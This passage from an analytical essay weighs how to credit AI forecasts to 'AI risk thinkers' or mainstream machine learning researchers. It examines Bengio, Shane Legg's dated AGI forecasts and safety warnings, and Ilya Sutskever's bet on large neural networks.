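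In the spring of 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quotes him as saying on April 5 that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. That October, Bengio published "AI and Catastrophic Risk" in the Journal of Democracy. According to the newsletter Obsolete, he and Hinton were also the lead signatories of a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Their names also come first on a position paper about losing control of AI. If the test is what someone has published, signing a short statement is weak evidence, but the article and the position paper are enough.

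Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* seems to point to an earlier date, because he writes there that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. However, the examples he gives of his past discussions are harms such as discrimination and the concentration of power. These fit a broad definition of AI safety, but they don't amount to an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Bengio became worried because his forecast changed, which shows how foresight can lead to concern. He was right about neural networks when few people were, but he underestimated how far scale alone would take them. He admits that he did not foresee how well language models would work. He found ChatGPT's mastery of language "completely unexpected", and he thought that GPT-4's further progress had probably come from more compute and from longer training or better data. His own papers had argued that deliberate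 reasoning would need ingredients that such systems lacked.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has much the same record on neural networks, but he remains unconvinced that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Classifying the three by their present opinions would credit two-thirds of their early success to AI risk thinkers and one-third to their opponents, even though they disagreed about risk only after they had done the work.

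The remedy is to count a forecast for the group only if the forecaster had met the rule by the year of the forecast and had not left the group by then. Under a publication rule, AlexNet therefore belongs to the record of machine learning researchers, and any forecast Hinton made in 2024 belongs to the record of AI risk thinkers. The other rules should be applied by date too, because people change jobs, drop labels and gain new reputations. The date a person met a rule, like the date of a forecast, should come from a document written at the time and not from later memory.

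### Two invented forecasters

In 2014, an engineer named Priya trains image-recognition networks at a large company and goes to the main machine learning conferences every year. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will destroy humanity, but she has told only her sister. Tom works for a charity that funds AI safety research, posts on LessWrong most days and calls himself part of the AI safety crowd. He thinks the danger is tiny and often says so.

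In the same year, Priya and Tom each publish a forecast that larger neural networks will soon write fluent prose. Priya bases hers on the falling error rates she sees at work, while Tom bases his on a long argument on the forum about how soon dangerous AI could arrive.

| Rule | Does Priya count? | Does Tom count? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | No |
| Publication | No | No |
| Affiliation | No | Yes |
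| Self-description | No | Yes |
| Recognition | No | Yes |
| Origin | No | Yes |

Tom counts among the people who worry about AI under four of the six rules, though he doesn't worry about it. If his forecast comes true, Matthews can fairly cite it as evidence that the community is a good place to learn about AI. Citing the forecast in support of the community's warnings would be odd, since Tom rejects them.

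Priya's success, by contrast, would be real evidence that worried people forecast well, but only her sister could use it. If Priya says in 2024 that she was afraid all along, readers have only her word for it.

The most workable approach is to define AI risk thinkers by publication and the AI risk community by strict affiliation, and to count the two groups separately. Tom is then a member of the community but not an AI risk thinker. Priya is neither, and her forecast is counted under mainstream machine learning. That is unfair to her, but the alternative is to accept unverifiable reports of private fears, which people can easily produce once they know how things turned out.

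### Belonging to more than one group

Nothing so far prevents an AI risk thinker from also being a professional machine learning researcher. Many careers span both groups, though people who compare "AI risk people" with "experts" usually assume that each forecaster belongs to only one. Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path: a student joins a group that reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads papers from the community's forums in the evenings. Either group could count a good forecast by this person as its own.

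The simplest solution is to count the person in both groups. This is accurate, but the credits then add up to more than the number of forecasters. If a pure AI risk thinker, a pure machine learning researcher and somebody who is both all forecast successfully, each group gets two credits, which makes four credits for three forecasters. If nearly all the successful forecasters belonged to both groups, the tally could not favour either.

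Splitting the credit keeps the total correct, with one and a half successes for each group in the same example, but an equal split is arbitrary. A researcher's forecast might come entirely from laboratory experiments or entirely from an essay about risk, and giving each group half a point would be wrong in either case. The origin rule could supply better fractions, but only with evidence about where the forecast came from.

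A third option is to treat AGI builders as a separate group: people who set out to build AGI when most of the field thought this unserious. DeepMind's founders fit that description in 2010. According to The New Yorker, repeated failures had led AI researchers to question the goal of building a mind, and they had turned to separate functions such as vision or speech. Even in 2015, Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it ridiculous to discuss Bostrom's worries so early because AI was "eons away". People who started a general AI company in that climate were neither representative of machine learning nor primarily critics of the technology.

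AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* offers a precedent for sorting forecasters this way. It divides published predictions of human-level AI into those by AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. For predictions made since 2000, the median dates were 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for the rest. The AGI researchers' median was close to the futurists' but 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers, a large disagreement within the field that merging the two groups of researchers would hide.

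However, AI Impacts also points out that if only the people most optimistic about a field enter it, the views inside it will be too optimistic, even if everyone's judgement was unbiased to begin with. This is a serious problem for a group of AGI builders. Hardly anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away starts an AGI company, so most of the group already held the forecast that the tally is meant to test. If AI progresses quickly, AGI builders will look prescient as a group, even if their judgement is no better than other people's.

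An AGI builder may also warn about AGI, so putting builders in a third group does not remove the overlap. Legg, for example, talks to applicants about the risks when he interviews them for jobs at DeepMind, according to TIME. A separate group is still useful because it keeps readers from automatically treating people like him as evidence about machine learning as a whole or about everyone who worries about AGI.

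### Dating the mainstream

The term "mainstream machine learning" also needs a date, because researchers' opinions changed a great deal. In the late 2000s Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main professional association, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of AI. Most doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, summed up the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, was less comfortable, and thought it would be hubris to claim 99% certainty of being safe for fifty years. In January 2015, after deep learning had taken off, a meeting in Puerto Rico produced an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial, which many prominent researchers signed.

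Later changes in expert forecasts could be just as quick. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Obsolete notes that this was 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. A writer who compares a forecaster with "what experts think" can get quite different results depending on whether they use the 2022 or 2023 survey.

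The people in the mainstream changed as well. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when the subject was out of fashion, and later won the 2018 Turing Award. The mainstream looks farsighted if it means the field as it stood in 2018, which includes the people who had been right, but it missed deep learning by definition if it means everyone who doubted neural networks in 2010. The three researchers were also outside the mainstream in their opinions but connected to it professionally, through posts at well-known universities. A fair test would define the field's 2010 membership by jobs or publications, include members with unfashionable views, and check what all of them had predicted.

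### Choosing the rule after the result

A writer who already knows who was right can usually find a combination of the six rules, the ways of handling overlap and the dates that makes a favoured group look good. This is a version of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a gunman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the tightest cluster of holes. Suppose that worrying about AI has no connection with forecasting skill, and that each of the six rules has a 20% chance of giving AI risk thinkers an impressive record by luck. If the rules were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Because the real rules overlap, the true chance would be lower, but still well above 20%.

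A writer can make this mistake without being dishonest. Hinton is an AI risk thinker today, so including him feels natural, as does leaving out a Summit speaker whose predictions nobody remembers. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake by treating anyone who builds AI for a living as an ordinary machine learning researcher, whatever they have written about its dangers.

One way to catch the error is to apply the chosen rule to people whose forecasts failed. If speaking at the Singularity Summit makes someone an AI risk thinker, both Legg and Hassabis count. So does the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose talk at the 2007 Summit was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". His forecast was conditional on effort, but 2016 passed without a singularity, and anyone who claims credit for Legg and Hassabis under this rule has to count Goertzel too.

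## Shane Legg's forecasts of human-level AI and his warnings

Shane Legg once worked for Ben Goertzel, whose forecast for 2016 failed, and the two of them popularised the term AGI. According to TIME, Legg came up with the term independently in 2002, five years after a physicist first used it. Legg was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil's book about where exponential growth in computing would lead. He took the idea of human-level AI seriously enough to start a doctorate in the subject in 2003. In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

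Legg also kept a blog, where he reviewed his predictions at the end of each year, so his early views are easier to date than those of most people who later ran AI companies. His early writing does not quite match his current reputation for having said for more than twenty years that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

### The forecasts of 1999 and 2009

Legg's oldest forecast is known only from his later recollections, which differ slightly on its date. In a blog post of December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. A year later he dated the prediction to 1999. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading Kurzweil.

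The 2009 post is much better evidence because Legg could not have quietly improved its figures afterwards. A sceptical blogger repeated them that same month in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, which argued that such forecasts were probably too optimistic because human intelligence is not algorithmic.

In the post, Legg replaced his single year with a probability distribution. His most likely year was still about 2025, but his expected value, the probability-weighted average, was 2028. He gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He explained that he had worked out his beliefs more carefully, not become more pessimistic, and that the chance he gave to the 2030s pulled the average up. His average was more than twenty years earlier than 2051, the median among ordinary AI researchers who published predictions after 2000.

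In the same post, Legg also predicted that the fastest supercomputers, which had improved exponentially for decades, would reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. Gwern, commenting under the post, logged this forecast on a public prediction site. In 2020 the fastest machine, Japan's Fugaku, reached a little under half that speed on the standard test, and no machine exceeded 10¹⁸ until 2022. The forecast was off by about a factor of two, which is a small error given that speeds were expected to rise several hundredfold over the decade.

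Carl Shulman, a researcher connected with the Singularity Institute, objected to Legg's confidence. He argued that most people with similar knowledge would not have put 90% of their probability between 2018 and 2036, so Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement. Legg replied that very few people followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then pointed to Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, and said he did not think Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, would help much in building AGI.

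Shulman's argument was stronger, because agreement among people already drawn to AGI is weak evidence. Legg's central date may still prove about right, but he gave little reason for being so sure of it.

### The log-normal curve

At the end of 2011, Legg wrote that his forecast was unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time can't be negative and the distribution has a long tail on the late side. This suits a project that might take decades.

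Those two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. Let T be the number of years from the start of 2010 until human-level AI, and let ln T have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard formulas for a log-normal then give:

mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 15

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(3σ²/2) = 1.2, so σ² is about 0.122 and σ about 0.35. The median, with even odds on either side, is e^μ = 15 × e^0.122, or about 16.9 years, which falls in late 2026. The 90th percentile is e^(μ + 1.28σ), or about 26.5 years, which falls in mid-2036.

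The reconstruction also fits the range of 2018 to 2036 that Legg published in 2009. The shortest period that contains 90% of the curve runs from 2018 to 2037.

It doesn't fit the answers he gave in June 2011, when a LessWrong interviewer asked for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no catastrophe halted progress.

| Chance of human-level AI | Log-normal with mode 2025 and mean 2028 | Legg's answers in June 2011 |
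|---|---|---|
| 10% | Late 2020 | 2018 |
| 50% | Late 2026 | 2028 |
| 90% | Mid-2036 | 2050 |

The middle dates differ by little more than a year, but the late ones are far apart. The chance that human-level AI arrives after 2050 is under 1% on the log-normal curve and 10% in the interview. A log-normal fitted to the interview answers would have its mode around 2022 and its mean around 2032, yet six months later Legg said that his prediction was still a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. He may have answered the interviewer in round numbers. Even so, the interview answers allow for much more uncertainty, which is what Shulman had wanted.

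The popular version of Legg's forecast combines these statements. He gave 2028 as a mean in 2009 and as a median in 2011. In 2023 he told TIME that he had made the 50% prediction more than two decades earlier and had not changed his mind, but in 2009 he had said that he had been predicting 2025 since 1999. A three-year discrepancy over a quarter of a century does not seriously harm his record, but it is a reason to check the original statements, because each retelling made the forecast look a little more consistent than it was.

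A larger change is that Legg became more optimistic than his 2009 forecast while keeping the same date. In December 2025 he again gave a 50% chance by 2028, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI*". The log-normal curve from 2009 puts about 43% of its probability before the end of 2025. Anyone who held that forecast and had seen no human-level AI by then would have had to discard that 43% and scale up the probabilities for later years. The new median would be late 2030, and the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 would be about 34%, compared with Legg's 50%.

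Legg had good reasons to be optimistic in 2025, since language models had improved enormously by then. But Hinton and Bengio had also moved to short forecasts, so Legg deserves credit for saying something unusual in 2009 rather than in 2025. He told TIME that both men had once thought him "pretty crazy".

### What Legg meant by human level

Legg did not define "roughly human level" in the 2009 post, but he did predict that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny that it had.

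He had already thought hard about measuring intelligence. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, he developed a measure that scores an agent π by how well it does across every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The factor 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The length of a program also depends on which computer runs it, so choosing a different computer changes which environments count most. Legg told Patel that this left a free parameter in his definition.

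He therefore came to think that human intelligence, in the kind of world people live in, was a more natural reference point. In the 2011 interview he had called "human level" a rather vague term, because a machine would surely be better than people at some things and worse at others. By 2023 he defined AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people typically can. He would accept a machine as AGI if it passed a broad set of tests and people then looked for ordinary mental tasks it failed at and found none.

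In December 2025 Legg called this "minimal AGI" and distinguished it from "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. According to The Decoder, he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. The test had also become stricter, as teams with full access to the system would now spend months looking for its weak points.

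Minimal AGI is close to the definition Legg gave in 2023, and "roughly human level" probably meant something similar in 2009. If so, he has kept the same target under a more modest name. But a reader in 2009 could reasonably have taken human-level AI to mean a machine that matches the best scientists as well as ordinary people. Legg's middle date for that is now between 2031 and 2034, at least six years later than he first predicted.

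The choice of definition affects forecasts inside DeepMind too. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis, who heads Legg's company, therefore thought in 2026 that AGI was still to come, a year after the date Legg considered most likely. This doesn't refute Legg's forecast, since its 90% range runs to 2036, but nobody can yet count it as a success.

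### The proto-AGI forecast

Legg made one forecast with an earlier deadline. On December 31, 2011, he wrote that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, all learned, with essentially nothing preprogrammed, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. This is a much better forecast to test than a date for AGI, because the deadline was the end of 2019 and most of these abilities are easy to check.

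The usual candidate is Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022. Gato is a single neural network that uses the same parameters to play Atari video games, describe images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Earlier systems had generally used separate networks for these tasks.

Legg's forecast failed on his own terms. Gato came more than two years after the deadline, did not process sound, and usually needed further training before it could do well at an unfamiliar task.

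Legg's forecast failed, because he had predicted that he would see a system that combined these abilities, and DeepMind was better placed than almost anyone to build it. But it was a near miss, since separate networks had plausibly learned each ability in some form by 2019, and a determined team could plausibly have combined them by then. In 2011, before AlexNet, few researchers would have expected one network to see, talk and move a robot arm even close to 2019.

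In the June 2011 interview, Legg was also asked what achievement would convince him that human-level AI was at most five years away. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and carry its understanding from one game to another. He said only that we would then "be getting close". DeepMind spent much of the next decade on the first part, learning a wide range of games from what the machine saw.

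### Algorithms and compute at DeepMind

In the 2009 post, Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More compute would still help, because researchers could use it to search for algorithms and could make do with less efficient ones.

Legg hoped to learn a lot from the brain, which he called "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". Neuroscientists had found that it used a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and he took this as a hint that an AGI should use it too. The cortex was the hard part, and he did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models good enough to take its place. The methods he listed included deep belief networks, an early type of many-layered neural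 network. He had just read that graphics cards could train these networks about a hundred times as fast as ordinary processors.

That was three years before AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, and it is the best evidence that Legg saw deep learning coming, because he named the general method and the hardware in a dated post. He was less accurate about the details. The other methods he listed, such as slow feature analysis and liquid computation, played little part in later progress, and the type of network behind GPT-3 did not yet exist. He also treated learned models as a replacement for one part of the brain, to be combined with other parts. He did not suggest that a single simple network would acquire most of the necessary abilities if it were made large enough.

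This closely resembles what Gwern later called the weak scaling hypothesis. In describing DeepMind's outlook in 2020, Gwern even borrowed Legg's 2009 phrases about finding and hunting for "the right algorithms". On Gwern's account, DeepMind expected to build something like a rat's intelligence first and thought that a human's would be more of the same. Its researchers worked through sets of games and simulated mazes, improving their methods gradually. Its Atari-playing program, Agent57, combined many separate techniques. DeepMind was willing to spend heavily on enlarging a design that proved able to grow, such as the board-game program AlphaZero, but it saw no need to stake everything on one idea. Gwern expected this steady approach to take another decade or two.

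Gwern thought DeepMind had not built GPT-3 because it did not believe in scaling the way OpenAI did. Yet the same essay put Legg on a short list of people who had foreseen the decade. A footnote partly explains this by attributing the weak hypothesis to Hassabis in particular. Gwern was unsure what Legg currently thought, but guessed from his accurate predictions in 2009 and some comments in 2018 that he still expected growth in compute to drive progress and AGI to arrive around 2028. Expecting compute to drive progress is compatible with either form of the hypothesis, so it places Legg among people who took neural networks and exponential growth seriously, but not among those who thought scale alone would be nearly enough.

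Legg's 2023 explanation sounds closer to the strong form. He told Patel that Kurzweil had convinced him that both compute and data would grow exponentially for decades. This would make algorithms that could use them more valuable, so people would be likely to find such algorithms, which would in turn attract more investment in compute and data. He reasoned that in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually unlock AGI.

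This is an excellent description of what happened, but the 2009 post contains no argument about the quantity of data. Legg may well have believed it then, but he described it in such detail only after language models had shown how much data mattered.

Legg's thesis gives him a stronger claim. It was about AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a perfectly rational agent. AIXI starts with an ideal predictor, which considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It then searches for the actions that should bring the most reward. No real computer could run it, but the design implies that a good enough predictor already has most of what a general agent needs. Legg also suggested in the thesis testing a machine's intelligence by having it fill in missing words in a text. Patel pointed out that language models train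 on almost exactly this task, and Legg agreed that events had followed the thesis closely.

Legg's thesis correctly explained why prediction matters, but it could not show that training a large network on internet data would produce a good enough predictor. That was the question on which OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed.

Even after GPT-4, Legg thought that AGI would need more than larger models. A language model has a short-term memory, which holds the text it is processing, and a long-term memory in its parameters, which training changes slowly. He told Patel that it lacked something in between, like the human ability to hear a name once and remember it the next day, and that adding this would require a new architecture. He also thought that real creativity required searching through possibilities. His example was a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program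 initially rated the move as unlikely, but its search showed that the move was very good.

Legg saw no serious obstacle to solving these problems with more research. According to a machine-generated summary of his December 2025 interview, Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, he made the same general point, that reliable AGI will take changes to algorithms and better data as well as larger models. He has consistently held the weak hypothesis since 2009.

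### The warnings

Legg warned about AI before he started a company to build it. On October 31, 2009, he spoke to about 50 people at a meeting of futurists at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), published two days later, describes the talk. Legg ended with a scenario for the early 2020s in which powerful desktop computers would be common, deep belief networks would work well, and researchers would understand how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be building AGI along these lines, and the most promising groups would get time on machines a thousand times faster than their own. On those machines, almost human-level programs might suddenly become superintelligent, with unpredictable results.

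On his final slide, Legg warned that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI, the term used around the Singularity Institute for AI that would remain safe for humanity however intelligent it became. This part of his scenario has held up well. By the early 2020s, large companies were racing to build more capable systems, and nobody had such a theory.

In the 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money for the problem but thought the bigger difficulty was cultural, because the subject would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI might come in their lifetimes. He also worried that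 by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, companies and governments might be secretly panicking, which could lead to an arms race.

Legg agreed with the Singularity Institute about the danger but disagreed about what to do. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a cautious group that did the safety work first would be unlikely to win the race.

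In a 2009 blog post about how to fund safe AGI, Legg wrote that the Institute seemed to be betting on a single, tightly constrained project, which "spells almost certain failure". He proposed an organisation that would act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. It would also develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to succeed, the priority would become making its design as safe as possible.

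The weakness of this plan is that Legg was counting on somebody to notice when a team was getting close and to shift the team's attention to safety in time, but his own Halloween scenario had suggested that the last step might be sudden.

DeepMind put people to work on safety, though slowly at first. Legg told Patel that the company hired its first safety researcher around 2013, and that the researcher would agree to work on safety only part-time because he feared damaging his career. Legg later led the company's technical work on AGI safety. He also conceded that DeepMind had probably accelerated AI's capabilities, though perhaps only a little, because many of the same advances would soon have been made elsewhere.

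By 2023 he had become more hopeful. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would solve the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. He now thought such AI could reason step by step about the ethical consequences of its actions while people checked its reasoning. When Patel asked how to make sure that it followed the right ethics rather than merely understood them, Legg said that was the challenge and returned to the need for checking. His optimism doesn't cancel his earlier warnings, but anyone citing him as a worried expert should give the year.

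### Which group Legg belongs to

Legg clearly qualifies as an AI risk thinker under the publication rule. He warned of catastrophe before an audience in October 2009, put his slides online, and repeated the warning at length in 2011. He published the December 2009 forecast two months after the Halloween talk, so it counts as a forecast by an AI risk thinker under a dated rule. Under that rule, the prediction he dates to 1999 would not count unless someone finds a warning from the same period. He told Patel, again from memory, that he had been worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind and had discussed it on and off with Dario Amodei, whom he had known since about 2005.

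The case for placing him in the AI risk community is weaker, although he had several ties to it. He won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch, argued with Yudkowsky online, gave his 2011 interview to LessWrong and spoke at the Singularity Summit. Any of these ties would make him a member under a loose definition, but probably not under a strict one. He was more like a friendly critic, who accepted the community's main fear and then did what the Institute considered most dangerous. Shulman's objections also show that the community did not simply share his forecast.

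Legg was an ordinary, if ambitious, academic researcher by training and employment. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the Swiss university's notice of his thesis defence, lists Hutter as his adviser and Jürgen Schmidhuber as co-adviser. Peter Dayan, a leading theorist of how the brain learns from rewards, supervised him at University College London. Legg also recommended papers by Hinton and Bengio on his blog. If mainstream machine learning in 2010 includes researchers with unpopular opinions, he belongs to it and the field deserves some credit for his forecasts.

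Legg's views were not typical of machine learning experts, so citing him to show that they generally saw AGI coming would be misleading. In 2022, on *DeepMind: The Podcast*, he recalled that ten or twelve years earlier AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that researchers had rolled their eyes and walked away when he raised it. He had described something similar in 2009, which is some evidence that he was not just flattering himself in hindsight. He wrote then that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers because they were afraid that other academics would call them cranks.

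Legg fits best among the AGI builders, since no other label explains as much of what he did. But he shares that group's selection problem. He went back to university, and later founded a company, because he already expected human-level AI, so it is nearly circular to count his forecast as evidence that AGI builders forecast well.

The origin rule leads to a similar conclusion about his worries. By his own account, his forecast came from Kurzweil's argument about exponential growth, and he has never said that thinking about danger led him to it. The Halloween scenario also began with expected progress in computers and algorithms and ended with the lack of a theory of safety. Legg appears to have been worried because he expected AGI soon, and his record gives little reason to think that the worry improved his forecasts.

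## Ilya Sutskever's bet on large neural networks

When Legg predicted in 2009 that deep belief networks would help people build an AGI, Ilya Sutskever was a doctoral student in the Toronto laboratory where Geoffrey Hinton had developed those networks. He went on to help build AlexNet, an influential translation system and the GPT models. He has done more than Legg to make large networks work, but he has given few dates or probabilities for his predictions, so anyone judging his foresight has to rely on papers, talks and interviews.

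### Why he expected large networks to work

Sutskever began working with Hinton in his second year as an undergraduate, he said on a podcast transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*. In the early 2000s, he explained, most researchers thought nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and their experiments seemed to confirm it. Their mistake was to start training with random weights that were too small. Each layer multiplies the signal by its weights, so if every layer halves the signal, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten layers. The output then barely depends on the input, and backpropagation has nothing to improve. Larger starting weights often solve the problem.

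Sutskever's confidence came partly from working with a fellow student, James Martens, on a better training method. Sutskever says in Beyer's interview *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* that this work taught him that a very large, deep network trained on a lot of data would "almost necessarily succeed". He says in Fridman's podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* that he realised this in about 2010 or 2011. Both accounts are recollections from after AlexNet.

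He also had an argument from biology. A neuron in the brain fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire only about ten times in the tenth of a second or so that a person needs to recognise a face. The brain must therefore recognise the face in about ten steps, with many neurons working at once. A ten-layer network also takes ten steps. Sutskever concluded that a large enough ten-layer network could do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, and that a big dataset would be enough to find the right weights.

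The last step is the weakest, because training may never find good weights even if they exist. Sutskever acknowledged in 2015 that no theorem showed training should succeed, and called it "a very fortunate situation" that it did. The argument also applies only to quick perception. Most people need much longer than a tenth of a second to add two three-digit numbers, so the argument gave no reason to expect that GPT-3 could do arithmetic.

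### Predictions from 2012 to 2015

In the 2012 AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that all their experiments suggested the network would improve if people simply waited for faster graphics chips and bigger datasets. They were right, and they published this prediction before most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks. But they were extrapolating from a success they already had, and only for image recognition. The main evidence of Sutskever's foresight before AlexNet is that he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet.

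Sutskever then moved to Google and worked on language. *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2014), which he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, describes a system that translates English into French without being given any rules of grammar. One network processes the English sentence a word at a time and turns it into 8,000 numbers. Another uses those numbers to generate a French sentence, also word by word.

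The team combined five of these models, each with 384 million parameters, more than six times as many as AlexNet. Together they scored 34.81 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. A conventional statistical system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.30. The neural system scored higher even though its vocabulary was limited to 80,000 words and it lost points whenever the human translation contained a word outside that list. The three researchers wrote that their approach had "much room for improvement" and would probably suit other tasks that turn one sequence into another. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks two years later.

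Sutskever was much bolder when he presented the paper at a conference in Montreal in December 2014. He ended by telling the audience that success was guaranteed if they trained a very big network on a very big dataset. Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) taught the argument to students in Toronto in *Success is the only possible outcome*, with slides credited to Sutskever. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* describes another talk from his time at Google in which he was just as confident about large ten-layer networks.

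In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (January 2015), Sutskever explained why neural networks had disappointed people. Computers had been slow, so researchers could build only tiny networks, and "tiny neural networks cannot achieve very high performance on anything". Datasets had also been too small. The essay was a guest post on a blog, but ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (2015) confirms its date by quoting it on January 15.

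These statements are public and dated, and later events have supported them. But they are hard to prove wrong, because if a large network fails, a believer can always reply that it was too small or needed more data, and Sutskever gave no figures for either. Kaplan and colleagues took a greater risk of being proved wrong when they published a formula in 2020.

He was also talking mainly about supervised learning, which requires examples paired with the right answers, such as labelled photographs or sentences with their translations. In the 2015 podcast he called the move from pictures to sentences "mainly a technicality". That was a strong and correct claim about how widely one method would apply, but each task would still have needed its own labelled training examples, which GPT-3 did not need.

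### The GPT models

At OpenAI, Sutskever and his colleagues began training neural networks on unlabelled data. In 2017 he, Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although they had trained the network without sentiment labels.

Radford, Sutskever and two others wrote the paper on the first GPT model in 2018. When OpenAI announced the model that June, it said the team had used only one machine with eight graphics cards and the text of a few thousand books, so there was a lot of room to improve the model with more compute and data. This was a good forecast of GPT-2 and GPT-3, though it contained no numbers. Sutskever deserves only part of the credit because the statement was the company's.

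A year later he was more emphatic. Gwern quotes him as saying in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." By then OpenAI was in a position to help make this happen. Kaplan, Amodei and other colleagues, but not Sutskever, wrote the paper that turned the belief into a scaling law.

### The argument from conviction

Gwern's 2020 essay also quotes Sutskever on why deep learning took so long. He said the ideas had all existed, but the field lacked data, compute and "conviction", the belief that mixing those ideas with enough data and compute would work.

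Gwern used this to explain why Google and DeepMind had not built GPT-3, despite having the chips, the money and the people. Five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, no rival had trained a comparable model, which suggests that something other than a lack of money or hardware held back the well-funded laboratories.

However, Sutskever was explaining a different episode. The data he mentioned was supervised data, which AlexNet needed and GPT-3 did not. He also left out a point he had made in 2015, that researchers could not train deep networks because their starting weights were too small. If he was right, they lacked technical knowledge as well as conviction, and conviction alone would not have made their networks work.

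Sutskever in effect replied to this in November 2025, when he told Patel that an experiment can contradict a correct idea because the program has a bug. A researcher who is sure that something like the idea has to work will keep looking for the bug, while one who always trusts the data will give up. Conviction may therefore have helped people discover the problem with the weights.

But conviction also keeps researchers working for years on ideas that are wrong. Sutskever's conviction helps explain how he succeeded, given that he was right, but it doesn't show that he had better reasons for his belief in 2011 than other researchers had for theirs.

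### From scaling back to research

In the same interview, Sutskever said that AI was leaving an "age of scaling", which had lasted from about 2020 to 2025, and returning to an "age of research". He dated the previous age of research from 2012 to 2020 and said the "scaling insight" arrived with scaling laws and GPT-3.

This complicates his reputation, because it puts AlexNet and the translation system before people understood scaling. He pointed out to Patel that AlexNet used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, used more than 64. In 2012 he was betting that networks would work if they were much larger than usual, but not yet that a company could keep multiplying their size and roughly predict the results.

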